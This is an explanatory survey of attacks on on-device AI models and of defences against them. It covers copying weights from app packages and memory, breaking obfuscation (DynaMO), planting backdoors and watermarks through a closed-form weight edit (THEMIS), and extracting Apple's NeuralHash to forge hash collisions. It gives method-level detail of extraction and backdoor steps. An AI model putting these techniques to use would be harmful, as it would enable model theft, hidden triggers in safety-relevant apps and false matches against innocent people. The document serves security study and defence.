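# Copying AI models from devices and replacing them with backdoored ones: attacks and protections

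## What is stored on the device and who might attack it

An on-device model is an AI model that a phone, browser, camera or car stores and runs itself. Developers use on-device models because they keep private data on the device, respond faster than models on a server and work without a connection. But the developer does not control the device. Anyone who holds it can try to copy the model, and an attacker who can change what another person's device loads can replace the model with a different one.

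For years most on-device models were small networks with a single task, such as sorting photographs, but many are now general language models. In April 2026, over 140 million devices had access to Gemini Nano, Google's language model for Android (McCullough, *Gemma 4*, 2026). The newest version needs recent hardware, and only seven phones supported it that August (Keverenge, *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, 2026). Google's Chrome browser also downloads Gemini Nano to laptops and desktops, where the local models take up about 4 GB (Android Authority, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*, 2026). Apple has built on-device models with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (roughly, learned numbers), the larger for its most capable chips. Its Core AI framework, the successor to Core ML, lets outside developers run models of up to 70 billion parameters on Apple hardware (InfoQ,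 *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI*, 2026). Vehicles run models that detect pedestrians and count passengers.

### What a deployed model consists of

Most of the file is weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with the model's structure, determine its output. The structure is stored as a computation graph, which lists operations such as multiplications and filters and the order in which the device performs them. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences on phones, also includes the input and output formats and supporting files such as labels, vocabularies and tokenizers. A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces a language model works with. A label list turns a classifier's numerical output into a word, so someone who swapped two entries in a skin-cancer app's label list would change its diagnoses without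 altering any weights.

For convenience, Google's container format for language models packs the model, tokenizer, weights and metadata into one file. The format does not hide them, and Google's *LiteRT-LM File Builder* includes a tool that lists and unpacks the contents.

Some features also need an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a general model for one job. Chrome's proofreading feature, for example, uses a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter, which Chrome downloads alongside the base model.

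Developers usually shrink a model's weights before shipping them. Quantization does this by storing the weights at lower precision, such as 8-bit integers, which saves memory and time. At 4 bits each, a billion weights take up about half a gigabyte, close to the 557 MB that Google lists for its one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. A file of that size is easy to copy and share.

### From the developer's server to the processor

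A developer trains the model on servers, converts it to a format for phones or laptops, compresses it and then delivers it. The simplest way is to put it inside the app. With Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, the store can instead send the model in the background after installation or when the app requests it. In both cases the model is saved in the app's internal storage. Each model pack can be at most 1.5 GB, and developers often fetch larger files from a separate host.

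Models also change after delivery. Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020) shows a flower-recognition app that starts recognizing roses after receiving a new model from Apple's cloud, with no change to the app's code. Chrome automates more of this process. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser tests the graphics processor, picks a larger or smaller version of Gemini Nano and downloads it. It checks for a new base model at startup and for new adapters daily, and it swaps in an updated model without interrupting service. Each of these update channels is a legitimate way to replace a model, so its security depends on who can use it.

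A device may run a different model file from the one it received. According to Apple's *Meet Core AI* (2026), an app ships a general version of its model, which the device compiles for its own chip and operating system. The device then caches the result and loads it from there the next time. Google's LiteRT-LM software also caches optimised weights. Checking only the downloaded file would therefore miss a change to the cached version.

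To answer a request, the device loads weights into working memory and does most of the arithmetic on an accelerator, either a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processor (NPU). Apple's 20-billion-parameter model is unusual because it stays in flash storage, and the device uses only 1 to 4 billion of its parameters at a time. Someone who captured the device's working memory at one moment would get only part of the model.

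| Stage | What is there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| App package or download | The model file and any adapters | Anyone who obtains the file, unless the developer encrypted it |
| Device storage | The delivered file, often with a cached version | The app, the operating system and anyone who controls either; encryption can still hide the weights |
| Working memory | Weights ready for use, and intermediate results | Anyone who can read the app's memory, unless protected hardware holds the weights |
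| Accelerator | The weights and data for the current operation | Usually a compromised operating system, unless the design isolates the accelerator or disguises the weights |

Encryption covers the first two rows better than the last two. Apple's Core ML encryption (still documented in Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*) keeps the model encrypted in transit and on disk. The operating system fetches a key the first time the app loads the model, and the decrypted version exists only in memory. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model copying, describes attackers who wait for that version, assuming that a readable copy must reach memory before the app can use it.

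### Extraction and replacement

Extraction means obtaining a usable copy of a model's weights and structure from a device, which is a failure of confidentiality. Replacement means making a device load a model other than the one its developer intended, which is a failure of integrity. Attackers often do both, since a copied model is a convenient starting point for a modified one, but the two attacks require different access.

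An attacker who wants to extract a model needs only one device that stores it. If a developer sends the same weights to millions of phones, the attacker can buy one of those phones, or install the app on a test device, and work on it undisturbed for months without relying on a victim's mistake. Huang and colleagues therefore consider attacks on the stored model often more practical than attacks that need control over a user's inputs.

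An attacker who modifies the model on a phone in a laboratory affects only that phone. To affect someone else, the attacker needs access to an update channel, a doctored app that the victim installs, control over the victim's operating system, or time alone with the victim's device. A demonstration that a modified model works therefore does not establish a practical attack unless it also shows how the model would reach a victim.

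Copying a model and replacing it also do different damage. Someone who copies a commercial model benefits from the money and research that went into it, but how much this matters depends on the model. Google already publishes Gemma 4, the base for the newest Gemini Nano, under an open licence, so extracting Gemma 4 from a phone would reveal little. Replacing it with a malicious model could still do harm.

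A copy of the model also makes other attacks easier. An attacker can use the weights to calculate which small changes to an image will alter the model's answer, and can test those changes in private. Even partial knowledge of the model helps. In an experiment called Smart App Attack, which Huang and colleagues describe, researchers worked from the public models that app developers had adapted and succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. Nayan and colleagues note that leaked models can also help people get past face authentication and help reveal whether a particular person's data was in the training set. If an attacker replaces the model, the wrong answers come from the model itself. For example, a face check might accept the wrong person, a medical app might call a melanoma harmless, or a camera might overlook someone.

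### Four attackers

It helps to separate attackers by where they stand.

| Attacker | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Curious owner | The app package, storage and usually memory of their own device | The model on their own device |
| Malicious app on a victim's device | Its own data and the answers of any model it may query; much more if it breaks the system's isolation | Its own files; other apps' models only after breaking that isolation |
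| Someone in the distribution chain | Whatever passes through their hands, unless encrypted | Models bound for many devices, unless the devices detect the change |
| Thief with physical access | Storage, subject to the device's encryption, and physical signals such as power use | One device, which the thief may return |

The curious owner is the attacker most likely to copy a model from a device. This category includes competitors, who can get the same access by buying a phone. Owners normally gain nothing by replacing the model on their own device, unless the model checks the person holding it. If a bank relies on a face check that runs on the customer's phone, for example, a fraudster has a strong reason to tamper with it.

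Phone operating systems keep each app's private files and memory away from other apps, so a malicious app can do little without a flaw in the system or administrator rights. Samsung's Knox security platform also protects encrypted models from direct inspection by third-party apps, but Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* warns that an app with permission to use a model can still attack it through queries. With enough queries and answers, an attacker can train an imitation of the model.

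The distribution chain includes the developer's staff, companies that host model files, suppliers of software components and unofficial app stores. It also includes outsiders who change the model in a genuine app and persuade people to install the altered version. Attackers in this chain are the best placed to replace a model, since one altered file can reach many victims.

A thief has only one device but can open it, attach instruments and measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions. An attacker who wants to replace the model needs the device only temporarily, and a camera on an outside wall may be unattended for long enough to do this.

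Real attackers can move between these kinds of access. Nayan and colleagues give the example of a health app that diagnoses skin cancer and diabetes. The attacker downloads the app and finds that the model is encrypted, so she runs the app and looks for the decrypted weights in memory. But the defender has moved the model into protected hardware, so she tries to infer its contents from the traffic between that hardware and the rest of the phone. When random shuffling prevents this, she asks the model questions and trains a copy on the answers. This last attack is hard to prevent completely because a useful model has to answer its users' questions.

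### What a backdoor is

A replacement model that gave obviously wrong answers would soon be noticed and removed. A backdoor is harder to notice because the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is an object, pattern or piece of text chosen by the attacker.

Let f be the developer's model and f′ the attacker's. Let x be a clean input, x ⊕ t the same input with trigger t added, and y* the output the attacker wants. The attacker seeks a model for which both of these hold:

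- f′(x) ≈ f(x) for clean inputs
- f′(x ⊕ t) = y* for inputs with the trigger

For an image classifier, the first condition usually means that the two models agree on nearly all clean images, or at least are about equally accurate on them. Researchers measure the second by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model gives the attacker's output. If 930 of 1,000 triggered images produce y*, the rate is 93%. A high success rate is of little use to the attacker if the model has become noticeably worse on clean images.

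A backdoor is hard to notice because a tester without the trigger sees a model that works. To use the backdoor, the attacker must get the trigger in front of the victim's device. Huang and colleagues consider control over inputs a strong assumption on phones, where users normally decide what to photograph or type. It is a weaker assumption for a car or a security camera. In their example, the attacker places a trigger on a real traffic sign to fool a sign recogniser. Similarly, a person who wants to fool a security camera can carry the trigger past it.

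A backdoor requires a change to the model, so in principle a device can stop it by loading only the original. This would not stop adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit mistakes in an unmodified model.

### The main protections

**Encryption** turns a file into data that only someone with the key can read. It protects a model during delivery and storage, but ordinary processors cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the device must decrypt them before use.

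A **trusted execution environment (TEE)** is a part of the processor and memory that the main operating system cannot read or change. Everything outside it, including the main operating system, its apps and usually the accelerators, is called the normal world. Because large models depend on accelerators, some designs use **weight obfuscation**, which transforms the weights so that an untrusted accelerator can compute with them and the TEE can recover the true result.

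**Secure boot** makes each piece of startup software check the next before running it, beginning with code built into the chip. It can keep an altered operating system from starting, but it does not normally cover a model that an app downloads later.

A **signature** is cryptographic proof that a file came from the holder of a key and has not changed since. It does not hide the file's contents, so it does not prevent copying. It prevents replacement only if trustworthy software checks it against the file that the device actually loads.

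**Attestation** is a statement, signed by a device's hardware key, about the software or files the device has measured. A remote server can check the statement before it releases a model or a decryption key. The statement covers only what the device measured, so a valid statement about the operating system may not cover the model.

Researchers have worked much more on copying than on replacement. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 studies in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* and found that intellectual-property theft accounts for about a quarter of the attack papers but half of the proposed defences. Huang and colleagues list only one of the defences they catalogue, MMGuard, as a protection against backdoors. It compares the model with a stored fingerprint when the app starts and stops if the two differ, which adds 449 milliseconds on average. MMGuard worked on 37 of the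 43 apps in its evaluation. But the check runs inside the app, so an attacker who can rewrite the app can try to remove it.

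## A survey of 46,753 Android apps and how their models were copied

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of how well apps protect their models. The team collected 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. They wrote ModelXRay, which inspects an app's files without running the app, and ModelXtractor, which runs the app and looks for its model in memory. They kept both tools simple to learn what a competent but not especially skilled attacker could do.

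### Finding models without running the app

An Android app comes as a package that anyone can download and unpack. ModelXRay first searches the package for machine learning frameworks, the software libraries that load and run models, by looking for words such as "tensorflow" or "caffe" inside each library. It then looks for models by file suffix and folder name. Suffixes alone would miss many models, since 24 of 100 apps that the team checked by hand followed no clear naming convention. To avoid counting ordinary files as models, the tool ignores files of 8 KB or less, files with unlikely suffixes, such as those used for photographs, and all files in apps without a machine learning library.

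To decide whether a model is encrypted, ModelXRay measures how random the file looks. A byte can have 256 values. If p(i) is the share of the file's bytes with value i, the file's entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

The maximum is 8 bits per byte, which a file reaches when all 256 values are equally common. A file using only 16 values equally often would score 4. Encrypted data scores close to 8 because it looks random, while unencrypted models from 360 Mobile Assistant typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold for encryption at 7.99, the average for the encrypted models they sampled. Compressed files also score highly, so the tool excludes them by file type.

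This threshold is so strict that the tool would usually misclassify even a perfectly encrypted file of just over 8 KB as unprotected. Such a file would usually score about 7.98, because it has too few bytes for the 256 possible byte values to occur almost equally often. This probably had little effect on the results, as the smallest copied model the team listed was 60 KB.

ModelXRay also missed entire apps when their frameworks were not on its keyword list. On a test set of 219 apps with models and 219 without, it missed 30 apps this way and had no false positives. The paper gives a miss rate of 6.8%, which is a share of all 438 apps, but the rate is 13.7% among the 219 apps that had models. In a second check, 3 of 100 apps the tool had flagged had no machine learning. Of the files it identified as models, 91% in a Chinese sample and 97% in a Google Play sample were models. The survey therefore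 probably undercounts apps with models. It also leaves out models that are downloaded after installation. The team found 109 apps that contained a framework but no model, and these would have to download one later.

ModelXRay found on-device models in 1,468 apps, about 3% of the collection, and 602 of those apps (41%) stored their models unencrypted. To copy one of these models, an attacker only has to download the app and unpack it. On Google Play, 74% of the apps with models left them unencrypted, compared with 41% on Tencent My App and 34% on 360 Mobile Assistant. 360 Mobile Assistant supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps, so it has the most influence on the overall figure. The unencrypted share is higher among individual models, at 65% (4,254 of 6,522), although the paper gives 77%.

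### Copying encrypted models from memory

An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so even an encrypted model ends up as a readable copy in the phone's memory. An attacker who owns the phone can modify the app or the system to reach that copy.

ModelXtractor adds monitoring code to a running app (instrumentation) and copies blocks of memory that might contain a model. By default it copies each block just before the app releases it, when the app has finished decrypting the model. This was enough for 12 of the 15 models that Sun and colleagues list individually. For the other three, the team copied all of the app's working memory or captured the model while the app was loading or decrypting it. The tool recognises models in common formats by their structure. For unknown formats, it looks for a block the same size as the encrypted file, since programmers usually reserve exactly that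 much space for the decrypted model.

The paper reports that this attack worked on 66% of the apps that protected their models, but that figure is based on few apps. Of the 866 apps that ModelXRay had flagged as encrypting their models, the team tried 82. It chose 23 at random from the 47 on Google Play and picked 59 of the 819 from Chinese stores, favouring widely used models. The team got the model to run in only 29 of the 82 apps and copied it from 18 of those. The success rate was therefore 22% of the apps tried and 62% of those where the model ran, rather than the reported 66%.

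Most of the other apps dropped out for reasons that had little to do with encryption. Some would not install on the test phones. Many of the Chinese apps offered loans or banking and required a local phone number or bank account before running the model. A local criminal could probably supply either one. The 11 apps in which the model ran but the tool failed to capture it are better evidence of protection, though Sun and colleagues attribute these failures to the limits of their simple method.

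The 18 copied models affect 347 apps, according to the paper, because many developers buy the same model from a supplier such as SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, and ship the identical encrypted file. One SenseTime model for liveness detection, which checks that the camera sees a living person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. The team compared file fingerprints and found that 347 apps contained one of the 18 models with the same protection. It did not attack all 347 apps, and a thief would not need to, because one copy of a shared model is enough. The 347 apps are 40% of the 866 with encrypted models (the paper reports 43%). The share is high partly because the team chose widely shared models to attack.

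Extra encryption did not prevent copying. One lending app encrypted each model, bundled the encrypted models and encrypted the bundle again. The app still had to remove every layer before using the models, and ModelXtractor captured the readable versions. A malware scanner left its model readable but encrypted the description of the more than a thousand features that the model took as input. The team captured that description when the app decrypted it.

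Some attackers may need to copy only a licence file, not the model itself. Suppliers often check this file before they let an app decrypt a model, and developers shipped these files unprotected. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one licence that 12 companies shared, and they suspect illegal use. At the time, the supplier Face++ charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline.

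File encryption stops people from collecting thousands of models by unpacking everything in a store, and decryption is fast. On a Pixel 6, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB file in 0.02 seconds. But encryption only delays an attacker who picks one app and runs it. Keeping the key in a TEE does not change this if the decrypted weights then go into ordinary memory. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors about their findings, and five replied. Two of the five said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those two was waiting for better hardware support.

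### What other surveys found

An earlier study by Xu and colleagues (2019), summarised by Nayan and colleagues, covered 16,500 Google Play apps and extracted 211 models. Developers had encrypted 19.2% of the models and obfuscated (disguised the contents of) 39.2%. The encryption figure is fairly close to the 23% of distinct models that were encrypted in the Google Play part of Sun and colleagues' survey. Hu and colleagues later extended this work to iPhones. According to Huang, Zheng and colleagues, Hu's team found models by looking for Core ML file types and used an app's Android version as a stand-in when preparing attacks on its iPhone version. A developer who ships the same model on both systems therefore gains little by protecting only one copy.

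In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) took a more automated approach. Their tool finds the model in an app, identifies the code needed to run it and generates scripts that make the app run the model for the attacker. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular Google Play apps, or 83%. This is not directly comparable with the 62% above, because they chose apps by number of installs, not by whether the apps encrypted their models, and counted a success when they could execute the model. An attacker who can do that can use the model for free without understanding its file format, but does not necessarily have a separate copy of the weights.

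Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most recent count in *THEMIS*, a paper about proving who owns a stolen model. They searched 63,121 Google Play apps in categories such as medicine, business and education, and found 403 that used TensorFlow Lite, Google's framework for running models on phones. These apps contained 1,345 readable models and 21 encrypted ones. Sun and colleagues' method recovered 7 of the 21. An improved version, which also traced the app's activity to fill in missing descriptions of inputs and outputs, recovered 19. The count of encrypted models may be too low, because the search relied on the usual TensorFlow Lite file names, which a careful developer could have changed.

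Nayan and colleagues repeated the static part of Sun and colleagues' survey on about 210,000 app packages dating from 2020 to 2023. They found 16,500 models, of which 48.81% were unprotected. Many of the models were copies of each other, and 33.83% of the roughly 3,000 distinct models were unprotected.

| Survey | Sample | Unencrypted models | Encrypted models copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2019 | 16,500 Google Play apps | About 81% of 211 models | Not tested |
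| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 apps from three stores | 602 of 1,468 apps; 65% of model files | 18 of the 29 that ran |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 210,000 packages from several stores | 49% of all models; 34% of distinct models | 0 of 10 |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | 63,121 Google Play apps, TensorFlow Lite only | 1,345 of 1,366 models | 19 of 21 |

The surveys all found many unprotected models, but they do not support a single percentage for Android as a whole. The results depend on the store, the framework and whether one counts apps, files or distinct models. Nayan and colleagues call their results consistent with the 34% to 76% range they take from Sun and colleagues, but that range describes apps in different stores, while their own figures describe models. Their sample is also very different from the one in *THEMIS*, since only about 7% of the models they collected were pure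 TensorFlow models.

Developers can put a public model in an app without changing it, so an unencrypted model may not have been secret in the first place. A popular public model would appear in many apps, which may help explain why the unprotected share in Nayan and colleagues' data falls when they count each distinct model once. None of the surveys separates public models from private ones, so they are better at measuring how many models are exposed than how much developers lose when models are copied.

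The percentages from 2019 and 2020 are out of date, as is the finding that only 3% of apps had a model. The 2025 figures are a better guide to current Google Play apps, but only for TensorFlow Lite and mostly for image tasks. None of these rates reliably describes apps that ship language models. Huang, Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2026 that research on the security of phone models still focused mainly on computer vision. A survey of app packages would also miss many language models, because developers often deliver large models separately, and an app that uses the phone's built-in Gemini Nano doesn't contain a model.

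### Which attacks and defences other researchers could reproduce

Nayan and colleagues also tested whether published methods work outside the laboratories that developed them. Their review lists 25 attacks and 25 defences. Code was available for 10 of the attacks, of which the team reproduced 8, and for 18 of the defences, of which it reproduced 16. Two graduate students had up to a week to get each project working. Some of the remaining projects lacked essential parts or had dead download links, and others depended on old software or hardware. Attacks on app packages were the easiest to reproduce, while methods that required special hardware or measurements of the device were much harder.

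Methods that worked on the original test models often failed on models from real apps. ModelXtractor handled only two file formats, and only 27 distinct models among the thousands Nayan and colleagues had collected were both encrypted and in those formats. They tried it on 10 of these and recovered no complete, useful model. With DeepSniffer, which infers a model's structure from memory activity, they reproduced the published results but could not process their own models. The ML-Doctor toolkit, which trains an imitation from a model's outputs, could not load any of the eight suitable models they had found.

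The result of zero out of 10 does not show that encryption had become effective. As in the original study, some apps would not run with monitoring code, and others required a foreign phone number or bank account. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. A year later, Huang, Zhang and colleagues recovered 19 of 21 encrypted models with an improved version of the same approach. The static findings are therefore much more reliable than the extraction rates. Anyone can scan many packages and get a similar kind of result. Copying a model from memory takes work on each app, and the success rate depends on how much time and local access the attacker has.

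### Disguising the model

Instead of encrypting a model, a developer can make it hard to read. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, presented a tool that changes both the model file and the framework that runs it. It uses five disguises:

- It replaces the names of operations with random strings, so that a convolution (a common image filter) might become "Tozwyu".
- It hides the weights and settings of each operation from anyone reading the model file.
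- It gives a false picture of the network's structure.
- It adds false connections between layers.
- It inserts extra layers that do not affect the answer.

The modified framework can interpret the disguised operations, so the app gives the same answers as before. According to Huang, Zheng and colleagues, the disguises slow the model by only about 1%, but they increase memory use by about 20% and add 3.2 to 59.8 MB to the app. They make it harder to convert the model to another format or study its weights for weaknesses. An attacker can still copy the disguised model together with its framework and use both as they are, so Sun and colleagues did not count obfuscated models as protected.

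The disguise also has the same weakness as encryption, because the framework must use the real weights when the model runs. Several of the same researchers showed this a year later in *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Their attack follows each disguised name to the code that carries out the operation and records the weights as that code loads them. To find the fake layers, the attack makes each layer in turn pass on its input unchanged. If the model's output stays the same, the layer is fake. The attack then works out what the remaining operations do by comparing their inputs and outputs.

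The researchers tested the attack on 10 models, including a fruit recogniser and a skin cancer classifier from real apps. On average, it recovered 98.76% of the weights to within 0.0001 of their true values and distinguished real layers from decoys with 99.89% accuracy. It took between 5 and 20 minutes per model. The researchers had disguised the models themselves with a known tool, so a developer's custom scheme might take longer to break. But an attacker who has identified the framework only needs to understand the part of its code that loads the weights.

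DynaMO is also the name of the defence that they propose in response. It tries to keep the true weights from appearing even while the model runs. Suppose that two successive layers compute

y = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. DynaMO multiplies W₁ and b₁ by a number a, and divides W₂ by the same number:

(W₂/a)(aW₁x + ab₁) + b₂ = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

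The result is identical, but someone who records the weights of either layer gets the wrong values. DynaMO chooses the pairs of layers at random, and they need not be next to each other. It also makes some of the added layers contribute to the calculation, so removing them changes the result and the earlier test no longer exposes them.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that this reduces the share of weights the attack recovers correctly from 98.76% to 52.52%, and increases memory use by 28.1%. However, the altered weights still produce the original answers when used together, so an attacker who copies the whole altered network has a working model, even without knowing the original weights. Huang, Zheng and colleagues see this as a general problem for obfuscation, since a disguised model must still compute the original function for legitimate users. Obfuscation can delay analysis, but it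 is a poor way to prevent unauthorised use.

### Proving ownership after a theft

A watermark lets a model's owner show later that a suspicious model came from theirs, though it doesn't prevent copying. The watermark that Huang, Zhang and colleagues use in THEMIS is a deliberate backdoor with a secret trigger. If a competitor's app gives the planted wrong answer to that trigger, this is evidence of theft. The owner only needs to query the app, so the check can work even if the thief has encrypted the copied model.

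THEMIS is meant for app stores, which could add watermarks for developers who lack the expertise. The store would have the finished app but not the training data, and TensorFlow Lite models are not designed for further training. The tool therefore extracts the model, rebuilds it in a form that allows changes, calculates new weights for one layer and puts the model back into the app. A replacement attack such as DeepPayload follows the same steps, and the paper acknowledges that someone could misuse the tool to plant harmful backdoors.

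The calculation is simple enough to do without training. For an image classifier, the last layer turns a set of features X into a score for each possible label, Y = XW + b, and the highest score decides the answer. THEMIS takes images that contain the trigger and swaps the scores of the correct label and the chosen wrong one, which gives a new table of scores Y′. It then solves for weights that produce those scores as closely as possible:

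W′ = X⁺(Y′ − b)

Here X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose inverse, a standard substitute for division when a matrix has no ordinary inverse.

In tests on three network designs and four image datasets, the watermarked models gave the planted answer to more than 80% of triggered images. Huang, Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 40% as evidence of ownership, a threshold they chose after comparing 100 watermarked and 100 clean models. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point when the store could find plenty of suitable data, but by as much as 12.76 points when it had no information about the labels, a loss few developers would accept. The tool succeeded on 327 of the 403 real apps. The others could not be repackaged or used unfamiliar decryption code.

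A watermark also creates a small risk for honest users. In one demonstration, a traffic-sign app identified a stop sign as "go straight" when the sign carried the trigger. The store would have to keep such triggers secret for as long as people used the app. For models that affect safety, a trigger that produces a harmless wrong answer would be safer.

A thief may also be able to remove or hide the watermark. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that it survived three attacks in which the thief trains an imitation on the model's answers. They did not test further training of the stolen model itself, reasoning that on-device models are read-only. Yet their own tool makes these models writable, and other researchers have converted them back into trainable ones. Huang, Zheng and colleagues add that a thief could convert the model to another framework or filter its inputs and outputs in ways that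 disrupt the response to the trigger. A missing response therefore would not show that the model was original, though a clear one would be useful evidence in a dispute.

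## Two vendors' models that were copied: Apple's NeuralHash and Google's Gemini Nano

Two public cases show what can happen after someone copies a model. They involve NeuralHash, a small network that Apple built to recognise copies of known photographs, and Gemini Nano, the language model that Google delivers to Chrome.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones and iPads in the United States would check the photos people uploaded to iCloud for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Encryption experts and privacy campaigners warned that the tool could enable mass surveillance, according to DW's *Apple rejects privacy claims over child abuse scanning tool* (2021).

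The phone was to use NeuralHash to compare each photograph with a list of known illegal images. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which is meant to produce the same code for pictures that look the same, without classifying what they show. An ordinary cryptographic hash would be useless for this because it changes completely when someone resizes the picture.

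In *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, Apple (2021) described the rest of the system:

1. The list contains only hashes that at least two child safety organisations, under different governments, have both supplied. The phone stores it in encrypted form.
2. The phone hashes each photograph and attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" to the upload. The phone itself never learns whether the photograph matched.
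3. Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only when an account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches.
4. A second, independent hash on the servers checks low-resolution versions of those photographs.
5. A human reviewer looks at them before Apple disables the account or reports anyone.

Apple had tested NeuralHash on 100 million non-CSAM photographs and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed one false match per million photographs when it chose the threshold. (This is a margin of about 33 times, though Apple calls it two orders of magnitude.) If errors occurred independently at that rate, even an account with five million photographs would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the threshold of 30 matches. An attacker who deliberately creates false matches breaks the assumption of independence, so the later checks matter.

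Apple put NeuralHash, the list and the matching code inside the signed operating system. It promised to send the same system to everyone and never to update these parts separately. Outside researchers could then inspect them, and a government could not make Apple give one suspect a different model. This strongly protected the model against replacement, but it also put the model on every phone, where people could find it.

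### From iOS 14.3 to the first collision

Apple published that document on 13 August, as MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported. Five days later, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that NeuralHash was already in version 14.3 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. According to the announcement, which iHorseHead reposted on a forum in *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*, Apple had hidden the code under disguised names. Ygvar exported the network to ONNX, an open format that lets different software run the same model, and rebuilt the rest of the algorithm in Python. Ygvar published the conversion tool but not the model, so people had to extract their own copies.

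Within hours, someone had produced a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash, according to a Motherboard report quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* credits Cory Cornelius with the pair. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* described it as somewhat reassuring that the attack images looked like meaningless patterns. But by early September, a website was showing photographs of kittens altered to share a hash with a photograph of a dog.

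### Why the weights make collisions easier to find

NeuralHash first turns a photograph into a list of 128 numbers, z, using a neural network. It then multiplies the list by a fixed matrix R with 96 rows and 128 columns, which gives 96 new numbers:

v = Rz

Collision code by the GitHub user owlwang uses a matrix of this size. The hash keeps only the sign of each number vᵢ. Bit i is 1 if vᵢ is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. Each row of R in effect defines a boundary in the space of possible lists, and the bit records which side the photograph's list falls on. Similar photographs should produce similar lists, which should fall on the same side of most boundaries.

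If the 96 bits behaved like independent coin tosses, an attacker choosing pictures at random would need about 2⁹⁶ attempts to match a particular hash. Finding any two pictures that match each other would take about 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion) attempts.

An attacker who has the weights can reach a chosen hash much faster. Suppose a certain bit needs to be 1, but the number that determines it is −0.4 for the current picture, which makes the bit 0. If a change to the picture raises the number to −0.3, the bit is still 0, so someone who sees only the finished hash can't tell that the change helped. Someone with the weights can see the improvement. They can also calculate how each pixel affects each of the 96 numbers, adjust the pixels slightly in the most useful direction and repeat. Training a network works in much the same way, except that it adjusts the weights instead of the picture. Educated Guesswork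 points out that perceptual hashes are vulnerable to this approach because they give similar pictures similar hashes, which lets an attacker move gradually from one hash to another.

A copied model may not produce exactly the same hash as the victim's phone. Ygvar warned that hashes differ by a few bits between devices, because small rounding errors build up over the network's 200 or more layers. So a forger would probably want to push each number well past zero.

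### Whether the collisions defeated the plan

Educated Guesswork describes two attacks that a copy of NeuralHash makes possible. In evasion, someone alters an illegal image until its hash no longer matches the list. In forgery, someone makes an innocent-looking picture match the list and sends it to a victim.

Evasion was the harder attack for Apple to stop. Apple could have tried to keep NeuralHash secret, but this would have undercut its promise that outsiders could inspect the system. However, people could avoid the scan without this attack by turning off iCloud Photos.

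To forge a match, an attacker needs a hash from Apple's encrypted list. Anyone who already has one of the listed images can calculate its hash with the copied model. The attacker must then make more than 30 matching pictures and get them into the victim's photo library.

Critics thought the collision pointed to a broader problem with Apple's system. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, wrote that Apple had apparently never considered "the adversarial context of the system as a whole". Apple replied that Ygvar had found a generic version, not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have collisions too.

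Apple had already assumed in its threat model that attackers would be able to study NeuralHash, and it gave deliberately altered pictures as the reason for the second hash. Schneier doubted that the second hash was part of the original design, because Apple's first specification did not mention it. But Apple had described it by 13 August, five days before the collision, so it cannot have been a response to the collision, though it may have been a response to the first week of criticism.

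The security researcher Nicholas Weaver thought that forgers could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with junk images. This seems right if the later checks work, but outsiders could not test the second hash, which Apple kept on its servers. Educated Guesswork notes that the second hash would help only if pictures that fool NeuralHash rarely fool it too, and recommends that Apple publish figures on this. Human review would probably prevent most false reports to the police, but reviewing could become a problem if attackers sent a very large number of pictures.

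The collision therefore defeated one of several checks. It also showed that a NeuralHash match alone was poor evidence, which Apple had already assumed when it designed the system.

### Collisions between unaltered photographs

Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism of its privacy and security, but NeuralHash is still on its devices, and Apple has not said what the model does there. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted it again, from an iPhone running iOS 16.2, to find out how often ordinary, unaltered photographs collide.

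NeuralHash gave the same hash to 12 pairs of clearly different pictures in a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. The first collision appeared after about 70,000 photographs, whereas random hashes would have taken trillions. An equally large set of pictures without people produced no collisions. Faces resemble each other, so the bits of their hashes are less random. Of the 96 bits, 30 were 1 in less than 35% or more than 65% of the face photographs. Heavy blurring increased this bias and raised the number of collisions to 270.

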